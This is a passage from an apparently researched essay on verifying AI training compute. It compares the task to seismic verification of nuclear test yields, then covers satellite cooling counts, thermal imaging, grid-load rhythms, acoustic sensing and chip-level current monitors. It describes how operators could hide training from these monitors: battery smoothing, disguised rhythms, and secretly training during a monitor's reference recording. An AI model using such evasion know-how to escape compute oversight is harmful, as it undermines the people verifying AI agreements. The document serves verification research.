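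The treaty's original 1974 protocol already provided for calibration. On ratification, each government was to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct part of its test sites. The United States did not ratify the treaty, at least partly because senators doubted that Soviet yields could be verified, so the governments did not exchange the data that would have improved verification. One weakness of the protocol was that it gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

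In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that scientists from each country measure an explosion at the other's test site, using both CORRTEX and seismology. This would provide the independent check that the protocol lacked. Teams visited each other's sites in January 1988, and later that year the two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

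The Nevada explosion came first. According to a Washington Post report cited by van der Vink and Paine, the CORRTEX readings were about 155 and 163 kt, both over the limit. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the American method had registered an American "violation", while distant Soviet seismometers had given 140 kt, the planned yield. If the true yield was 140 kt, CORRTEX read 11 to 16% too high, well within its claimed uncertainty.

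The Kazakh explosion followed on 14 September 1988. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives 113 kt from body and surface waves together, using earlier calibration curves. *Statistical Study of Soviet Nuclear Explosions* (Jih, Wagner and Shumway, 1993) gives 112 kt from the very start of the P wave. Both estimates are close to the 113 to 117 kt that Ringdal and Marshall had found from distant stations.

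The US government refused to release the official yield of the Kazakh test or the yields of five earlier Soviet tests that Moscow had supplied. In a sworn statement, an NRDC scientist said that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow was willing to publish the data. Outside researchers had to rely instead on the yields of many older explosions, which a Soviet journal published in 1989. A Norwegian station had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent of these explosions, and all four seismic estimates were within 30% of the published yields. That fits a factor of 1.3, but four tests are a small sample, and the Soviet Union itself was the source of the published yields.

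Jih and colleagues put the difference between Kazakhstan and Nevada at 0.35 magnitude units for yields of 100 to 150 kt. If that is right, the official correction of 0.2 had made Soviet tests near the limit look about one and a half times their true size. They also found that P-wave readings in the southwest of the main Kazakh testing area were only 0.07 units too high relative to those in the northeast, about half of Ringdal and Marshall's figure. Even that difference changes the estimated yield by more than 20%, so one calibration explosion may not be enough for a whole test site. Where a calibration does apply, it corrects old estimates as well as new ones. If a developer let inspectors measure one training run, that measurement would likewise correct both old and new outside estimates of training compute.

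### The 1990 protocol

The two governments replaced the treaty's verification rules with a new protocol, and the US Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the new rules provided for hydrodynamic and seismic measurement of any test with a planned yield above 50 kt, and on-site inspection above 35 kt. The parties also had to exchange information about the boundaries and geology of their test sites. A state could therefore use both methods to measure tests well below the 150 kt limit, without waiting for a suspicious one.

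Ratification followed on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, on 24 October, so no Soviet explosion took place under the new rules.

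## Satellite images: estimating a data centre's power and chips

The 1990 protocol gave foreign inspectors access to nuclear test sites, but no treaty gives them similar access to data centres, so outside estimates of AI computing usually start from satellite images. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and at large AI sites the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. An analyst can count the fans, estimate how much heat they could remove, and work back to the power of the computers and the number of chips. This gives the site's capacity, but not how much of it is in use.

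The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for 96 AI data centres, which it says hold just under half of the world's AI computing capacity. Together they have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity their computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other organisations' databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers read that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and then searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data centre already identified in Indiana.

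From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a nearby electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Analysts need commercial images to count cooling fans, with each pixel covering 30 cm or less.

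These features do not show that the computers inside run AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch AI identifies them mainly from company disclosures, permits and news reports. A government looking for a rival's secret data centre would have less of this information.

### From fans to megawatts

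The analyst first identifies the type of cooling. A cooling tower evaporates water beneath a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans that blow outside air across a coil. Some sites instead use air-cooled condensers, which have large fans like those of a cooling tower but don't evaporate water.

Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It uses this relationship to estimate the capacity of each unit in an image, and then calculates

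IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's maximum power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

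Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the first step works. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the capacity is

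144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

This agreement is only about cooling, though. Google's cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2, so the first formula implies an IT power of 175 to 210 MW for the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building at the site. The difference could be explained if Google installed far more cooling than its present computers need, perhaps as a reserve or for hotter chips later. But an analyst with only the fan count would have overestimated the IT power more than twofold.

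### From megawatts to chips

If a company has disclosed the type and number of its chips, Epoch AI can calculate the IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and other parts in the same machine. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but companies seldom publish the inputs.

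Usually the analyst has to go the other way, from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one chip, and the server overhead is the whole server's power divided by the power of its chips. An Nvidia H100 and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, or 1.5 with the IT overhead, so 100 MW of IT power could run about 67,000 H100s.

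Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a finished building, so Epoch AI infers the type from the owner and the opening date. It uses its records of which companies have bought which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that was running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

Finally, to compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts their capacity to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed:

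H100e = number of chips × peak speed of one chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s)

The divisor is the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use. This is twice the speed in the European Commission's example, which is for 16-bit numbers, so confusing the two would make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

The choice of chip can matter even more than the estimate of power. Epoch AI lists the same IT power for all five buildings that it expects at Omaha, but very different computing capacities:

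| Building | Opening (estimated) | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The third building has almost three times the capacity of the first because Google's newer chips do more computing with the same power. If Google replaced the first building's chips with newer ones, its capacity could rise as much without any change to the cooling towers outside.

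### Checking the estimates

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model's predictions were very close in both. In other cases it had only a reference value, such as the IT power calculated from a disclosed number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference. Larger errors are possible because the heat a given unit can remove depends on how the operator runs it. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as little as half or as much as double the prediction.

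Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Seismologists state their uncertainty for 95% of cases, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre and 95% within 1.96. The equivalent factor of uncertainty is therefore

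1.4^(1.96 ÷ 1.28) = 1.7

An estimate of 100 MW would then mean that the true IT power is between about 60 and 170 MW. This uncertainty, a factor of about 1.7, is slightly smaller than the factor of 2 that the US government claimed for its estimates of Soviet tests, and slightly larger than the 1.5 to 1.6 that the Office of Technology Assessment thought possible with several seismic methods combined. But it covers only the IT power, and the number of chips and their speed add further uncertainty.

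The figure may also be optimistic, because Epoch AI reduced its largest error by adjusting the model partly to fit the reference data. In 1956, the US Air Force similarly judged its acoustic formula by the tests it had used to derive it. A better check would use data centres that played no part in building the model and whose owners later disclosed their power.

Analysts can reduce the error by combining several kinds of evidence, as seismologists do. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total facility power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, based on reports of the site's power, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Air quality permits also help, because they often list the backup generators. Many companies install enough of these to power the whole site, though the largest AI sites increasingly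 have less backup. Permits and company statements both come from the operator, which could falsify them to mislead outsiders.

### Mistaken and hidden cooling

The cooling model can be badly wrong if the analyst mistakes one type of equipment for another. Each two-fan cooling tower at Omaha can remove about 30 MW of heat. By Epoch AI's figures, 121 air-cooled chillers at another site could support about 200 MW. That is less than 2 MW each, although a single chiller may have more than 20 fans.

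Epoch AI made this kind of mistake at Fairwater, a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin. The researchers took the large fans there for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. The mistake biased the estimate, just as using the Nevada formula for a test in Kazakhstan would, and counting the fans again in a sharper picture would not have removed the bias. Epoch AI noticed the problem because the result was implausible, but a smaller error of the same kind might go unnoticed.

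Some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centre, have no obvious fans outside to count, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. Amazon's building can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Small sites are also hard to identify from satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of ways to enforce an AI agreement, calculates that a site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Such an array would look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100e doesn't need equipment that large.

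### The dispute over Colossus 2

In January 2026 Epoch AI used its method to contradict a public claim by Elon Musk about Colossus 2, a data centre his company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk announced on 17 January that the site was operational and was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run its 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. It expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a repost of a Tom's Hardware article, put the site's cooling capacity at about 350 MW.

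SpaceX's later filing for its stock market listing supports Epoch AI. SpaceX, whose AI division now owns the chips, described the first group as about 110,000 chips using about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the servers alone. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need about 1.2 GW, more than three times the cooling that Epoch AI had counted.

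The last step of the method converts the number of chips to H100 equivalents (H100e), and the same filing provides an example. The 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips each have a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, compared with 1.979 × 10^15 for an H100. Multiplying 110,000 by the ratio of these speeds gives the 278,000 H100e that Epoch AI lists for this stage of the site.

Epoch AI's record puts the IT power at 239 MW in January, 490 MW in early April and 946 MW in mid-June. With a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power would have been about 335, 690 and 1,320 MW on those dates, so the site probably passed 1 GW between April and June, which fits the forecast of May. The earlier forecast in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW in February, was less accurate. Analysts can count installed equipment much more reliably than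 they can predict how fast a company will install the rest.

The filing also allows a rough test of the cooling model. Epoch AI estimated that the 121 chillers visible in September 2025 could support 200 MW, about 16% less than the 239 MW it later derived from the filing. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had separately estimated about 200 MW of cooling in 2025, enough for around 110,000 chips. In June 2026 the visible cooling could support about 850 MW, 10% less than the 946 MW in Epoch AI's record.

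Both differences are well within a factor of 1.4, but this is not a strict test. xAI may have added chillers between the September image and the start of operations in October. Also, although the filing gave the size of each group of chips, Epoch AI decided which satellite image each group belonged to.

### Company announcements compared with images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two more sites and tests how closely companies' statements match photographs. It is not an outside review of Epoch AI's method, because its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI.

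The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre on 15 October 2024 and said that work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground even though each pixel is ten metres across.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also said that the data centre would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

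The second site is Colossus 1, xAI's older data centre in Memphis. The local utility had labelled one substation there as 8 MW and another as 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as the second, so the report's author inferred another 150 MW. The utility announced a planned total of 300 MW, close to the sum of the three. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW.

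The 300 MW figure is only a rough benchmark, because it covers only grid power and the site also had its own gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now estimates the IT power at 340 MW and the computing capacity at 276,000 H100e. The first group of chips at Colossus 2 had almost the same capacity but needed 30% less power.

The Federation's report concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside. Images taken before the roof goes on can sometimes reveal more than later ones, because the layout of the unfinished floor is still visible and may indicate how many rows of computers the building will hold.

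### Thermal images: is the site running?

Ordinary photographs rarely show whether the computers are switched on. Epoch AI marked the first Omaha building as operational partly because six months had passed since the builders finished the roof. Thermal cameras can provide more direct evidence because they record infrared radiation, and hotter surfaces give off more of it.

The clearest independent results come from low-flying aircraft and concern gas turbines, not computers. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, photographed 35 turbines at Colossus 1 from the air. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running. The center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that a second flight later that month, with a thermal camera, showed more than 30 running.

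In late January 2026 journalists flew a thermal drone over the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running. Public records showed that 18 had run at some point since November. The two counts are consistent because a thermal image captures only one moment. An analyst who knows the output of the running turbines can set a lower limit on the power reaching the site, provided nobody else uses the electricity.

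Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than its surroundings. A data centre's coolers blow out air only somewhat warmer than the air outside, so the same technique may work less well on them, especially from orbit.

An independent study suggests that a data centre's heat can be faint in satellite images. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes the research, which followed 12 data centres near Tokyo through 13 years of thermal images. The daytime ground temperature at a site fell by about 2°C once the data centre opened, because its pale roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it had replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to see, the change directly over the buildings was negligible.

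In drier climates the researchers did find some warming at night, but it began during construction, before anyone had installed servers. An ordinary warehouse would have caused the same change, so a warmer site does not prove that computers are running. But the study measured ground temperatures over whole buildings and their surroundings, and a sharper camera might still pick out individual coolers.

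Sensors on the ground can detect the heat in the air instead. Researchers at Arizona State University found that air downwind of data centres around Phoenix averaged 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than air upwind, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. They could measure the difference up to about 540 metres away, so an observer would have to be close to the site, which a rival state might not allow.

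SatVu, a British firm, sells thermal satellite images in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images can show which chillers and substations are active, and can reveal that a data centre has started up days or weeks before its owner announces it. The document is a sales pitch to investors and gives no error rates or comparisons with operators' records. The Federation of American Scientists' report lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research. It says that images from SatVu's newest satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, are probably sharp enough to show useful features.

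Estimating megawatts from such an image would be harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2 records infrared at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. Satellites that measure the absolute temperature of the sea use the difference between readings at two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapour in the air. HotSat-2 cannot make this correction, so it is probably better suited to showing which coolers are warmer than others than to measuring how much heat each gives off.

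A reliable measurement of heat would still be valuable, because installed capacity overstates use. Epoch AI says that data centres' power use typically averages 60 to 80% of capacity, since some equipment is always idle or under maintenance. But heat does not show what kind of computing produced it. For example, the 700 MW site in Rockdale, Texas, that SatVu presents as a working data centre mines bitcoin.

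## Electrical load, sound and vibration: telling training from other work

A data centre that trains AI models and one that mines bitcoin can give off the same amount of heat, but their electrical loads may fluctuate differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, about once a second. A fast enough power meter can record this rhythm. Microphones and seismometers might also detect the cooling equipment.

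### Why training has a rhythm

Developers divide a large training run among thousands of chips and carry it out in short steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine these results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so they all have to wait for the slowest one.

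A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, but may drop almost to its idle level during the exchange. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describe the pattern. For an H100, *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop at 80%, within milliseconds. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so if 50,000 of them paused at once, the load would fall by

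50,000 × 700 watts × 0.8 = 28 MW

The swing grows with the number of chips. Choukse and colleagues say it can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, and *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts it at up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds. The chips also pause together, less often, when the run saves a copy of the model in case of a failure.

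Choukse and colleagues recorded the power of a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second), so a cycle lasted between a third of a second and five seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 hertz, during the high-power part of each cycle. It says that real-world data on such loads is lacking.

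Inference does not produce similar electrical patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Users' requests arrive at different times and vary in length, and a server adds and removes them continually, so the chips do not pause together.

### What a power meter has to record

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out how good a meter would have to be to pick out this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated five-minute recordings of a data centre's total load. The main job was a training run in some recordings and inference in others. All the recordings included smaller background training jobs, which accounted for a tenth of the peak power.

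The rhythm of a real training run drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network can slow every iteration for seconds to hours, so a test for one fixed frequency tends to miss it. Kimpson and colleagues instead cut each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured how strongly the power varied at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. An algorithm then searched for a strong frequency that stayed the same from one piece to the next or changed only gradually. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for passive sonar.

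The method detected at least 96% of the training runs when the alarm was set to go off wrongly in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When it averaged over a full second, the method detected only about a third of them, because if an iteration also lasts about a second, each reading covers one whole rise and fall in power and all the readings come out the same.

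A 1% error rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a site that did no large-scale training would set off about three false alarms a day. To reduce this, Kimpson and colleagues also combined the recordings from a whole day, which lowered the rate to about one per thousand days.

They then simulated operators who altered their training to disguise the rhythm. Most of these attempts hardly reduced detection. The most effective one escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in a small trial it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. That trial used a model with 30 million parameters, so the extra computation needed for a leading model could be quite different.

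The records that electricity companies normally keep are much too coarse for this method. UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and south-east England, provides half-hourly figures for 96 data centre sites. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* interprets them as showing new capacity switching on and use rising during training runs. But each figure averages about 1,800 one-second cycles, which removes the rhythm, and a surge in users' requests could cause the same rise. Half-hourly records are more useful for measuring how much electricity a site used between two dates, which satellite images of its cooling equipment cannot show.

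An inspector with a faster meter still could not prove that a site was training AI. Scientific programs that repeat the same cycle can produce a rhythm similar to training's, and so can inference on large batches of documents. Some hardware also produces its own rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues measured a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz from power management on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. An inspector would have to learn what is normal at each site, much as seismologists learn which stations tend to read high. Even if the rhythm comes from training, the inspector could not tell from its presence how many FLOP the run has used.

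### Smoothing the load to protect the grid

Electricity companies want to eliminate these swings. Turbines and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they vibrate most easily, and a load that rises and falls at one of those frequencies can damage equipment. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida disturbed the grid with a swing of about 200 MW. According to Choukse and colleagues, the oscillations stopped only when the unit was taken out of service. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that utilities have begun to flag the fast oscillations from AI training as a reliability concern.

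One remedy is to give the chips useless calculations to do while they wait for the exchange. Choukse and colleagues built software that does this, and it slowed the training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software completely removed the training pulses on a cluster spanning a whole region. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes using this approach on real training jobs.

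Nvidia's GB200 chips can also hold their own power above a set floor, which the operator can raise to 90% of the chip's rated maximum. Because the chips can briefly exceed that maximum by 10%, their power can still vary by at least 20% of it. Choukse and colleagues calculate that this feature alone could not keep the power of a 100 MW job within a 10 MW band. A meter outside might therefore still pick up the rhythm, though more weakly. The feature also wears out, so it is uncertain how widely operators will use it. Oracle says it lasts one to two years, depending on use, while Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable for a chip that is typically used for five years.

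Batteries or other energy storage can flatten the load without wasting much electricity, by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they calculate. Choukse and colleagues consider the server rack the best place for them. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that would turn the sudden 80% drop into a gradual change in grid load over tens of seconds.

A steady load is therefore ambiguous. The site may not be training anything, or it may be training with power equipment that smooths the load, which an honest operator also has good reason to install. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, but they acknowledge that such storage would hide the rhythm from a meter outside. An inspector could put a second meter between the storage and the chips. If the storage is inside the racks, however, that meter has to go inside the building,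 which requires the operator's consent.

Smoothing also biases estimates of training compute upward. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% power floor on their recorded training job, energy use rose by 10.5%. The extra electricity isn't used for training, so an analyst who estimated FLOP from total electricity use would overestimate the run's compute by the same proportion.

The beginning and end of a run are harder to hide from an outside meter. Hiding them would take very large batteries, and Choukse and colleagues doubt that the expense is worthwhile for events that happen so rarely. An operator can spread the change in load over several minutes to suit the utility, but the meter will still record it. Unless other work keeps the load just as high before and after the run, that record could help an analyst estimate how long the run lasted, which is one of the four quantities in the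 European Commission's hardware formula.

Sensors elsewhere on the grid might pick up the swings without anyone entering the site. Nvidia notes that sudden changes in a data centre's load can reach other customers as spikes or sags in voltage. In principle, an observer could record the rhythm of the swings from a socket in a nearby building. No one seems to have published a test of whether this can identify training. Other customers' loads would disturb the same voltage, and the smoothing that protects those customers would also weaken the signal.

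### Microphones and seismometers near the cooling plant

Fans and pumps produce ground vibrations and low-pitched noise that carry some distance. There seems to be no published field test of acoustic or seismic monitoring at a data centre. The closest evidence comes from a study that the US nuclear security agency's office for detecting weapons proliferation funded at the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

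The reactor is a reasonable stand-in for a data centre in the amount of heat it produces. *Monitoring Power Levels of a Nuclear Reactor with Seismo-Acoustic Signals* gives its power as 85 MW, so its cooling tower has to remove about as much heat as one of Google's Omaha buildings, which has an IT power of 79 MW, produces. The reactor runs for about 24 days at a time and then shuts down.

Researchers placed a seismic station and acoustic sensors near the reactor. The instruments picked up vibrations from the fans and pumps at the cooling tower, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data*. The researchers then trained several machine learning algorithms on a year of recordings to recognise the reactor's state.

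ORNL's *Seismic — Feeling it out* reports that the best algorithm could tell whether the reactor was on or off with 98% accuracy. Ground vibrations contributed more than sound, and the two together worked better than either alone. The algorithms did less well at recognising when the reactor was starting up or estimating its power level, but *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor* (2022) concludes that the recordings contain useful information about both.

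A large data centre seldom shuts down completely, so its power level would matter more than whether it is on or off. Weather makes that level harder to estimate, because fans may have to work harder on a hot day to remove the same amount of heat. Slides from the US Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D (2021) present the reactor as a "challenge problem" in estimating power under variable weather.

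The researchers also trained the algorithms on recordings for which they knew the reactor's actual state. An observer outside a foreign data centre would have no record of its actual state to train on. Algorithms trained at Oak Ridge might fail on different fans or different ground, just as the Nevada magnitude formula failed in Kazakhstan.

Distance is another limitation. Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, recorded the reactor at full power with three sensors 69, 101 and 914 metres away, all on the laboratory's own land. At a data centre, sensors at the two shorter distances could easily be inside the fence.

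Even a good estimate of the power level would not be enough to tell training from inference. The cooling water and metal warm and cool slowly, which smooths out second-to-second changes in heat, and fan speed is unlikely to change with each iteration. Acoustic sensors close to the chips might do better, but this work is at an early stage. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, describes a plan to test microphones, a thermal camera and magnetic sensors on a rig of six consumer graphics cards.

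### A current probe on one chip

The most accurate results so far come from sensors right beside a chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary supply cable of a single Nvidia H200. The coil is a loop that measures the current in a wire without touching the conductor, by sensing the changing magnetic field around it. They made 930 recordings covering 17 AI models during training and inference. According to Kimpson and colleagues, an algorithm separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

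That accuracy does not carry over to a meter at the fence. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not respond below 34 hertz, so the algorithm was using variations much faster than the one-second rhythm of a large run. Power supplies and wiring smooth out these variations before they reach the fence, where the loads of thousands of chips are also combined.

An algorithm that learned to detect training from examples may also miss kinds of training that were not among them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach. The operator declares what a chip will be doing, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current does not look like that work. The monitor needs examples only of the permitted work.

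Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, again with a Rogowski coil on the auxiliary supply cable, while the chip was idle, training an AI model, running one (inference) or doing non-AI work. The model had only 168 million parameters. Kimpson then fitted an algorithm called an isolation forest to the idle and inference recordings. The algorithm repeatedly divides these recordings at random and counts the divisions needed to separate one recording from the rest. An unusual recording needs fewer divisions, so it gets a higher score. The monitor flags any stretch of current whose score exceeds a threshold.

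The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson alternated short episodes of training with declared inference on the same chip. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and Kimpson counted these as detections only in runs where the monitor had rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

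The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The rest was inference, which is what an inspector would mostly be monitoring. No false alarm occurred during inference, but with less than half an hour of testing, the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. Even at one per 8.8 hours, a building with 26,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce about 3,000 false alarms an hour, which is far too many. Inspectors would have to raise the alarm threshold or combine readings from many chips, and Kimpson did not test either on a cluster.

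An alarm also means only that the chip is running something undeclared. When Kimpson ran non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms were correct because the programs were undeclared, but the score could not distinguish the programs from training.

The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the mistake is usually obvious. When idle time was left out, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are making the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. When training made up 7% of the data the algorithm learned from, it flagged none of another training run of the same kind. It also raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so nothing would have warned the inspectors that the monitor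 was missing training.

Kimpson's method of measuring signals such as supply current needs a great deal of cooperation from the operator. Somebody has to get inside the server to clamp the coil around the cable. The operator has to declare every kind of work the chip will do, then run each one on that chip while inspectors record it. Kimpson accepts that inspectors must witness these recordings to make sure that no training takes place. Kimpson also writes that the signals can be measured "without the operator's cooperation", but this is true only of the measuring itself, because the coil does not depend on the operator's software or reported figures.

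They would also need to come back several times, because a reference taken from about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. In these respects the coil is more like CORRTEX, whose cable ran down a hole about ten metres from the bomb, than a seismometer in Norway.

### From joules to FLOP

Once an inspector knows that a chip is training, they must still estimate how much computation it has done. *FLOP around and find out* proposes estimating the FLOP of a training run from physical readings of the chips, so that developers can keep their code and data secret. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* tests the idea on a small computer board, which is very different from a data centre.

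Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how large the errors could be on a data-centre chip, the A100. The energy a chip uses can be written as

E = r × C + E₀

An inspector who knows how much energy a chip uses per operation, and how much it would use without computing anything, can calculate the number of operations from the electricity meter.

However, r varies widely. On one A100 running matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a factor of 25. Most of this variation came from the number format, because 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit. The data also changed r by almost a factor of two, since multiplying by zero, for example, switches fewer transistors.

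If the inspector knows that the chip is using 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A middle value of about 1.55 would be wrong by at most a factor of 1.4. That is close to the accuracy that calibrated seismology achieved for Soviet tests, but the range comes from one model of chip running one type of calculation at a nearly constant clock speed.

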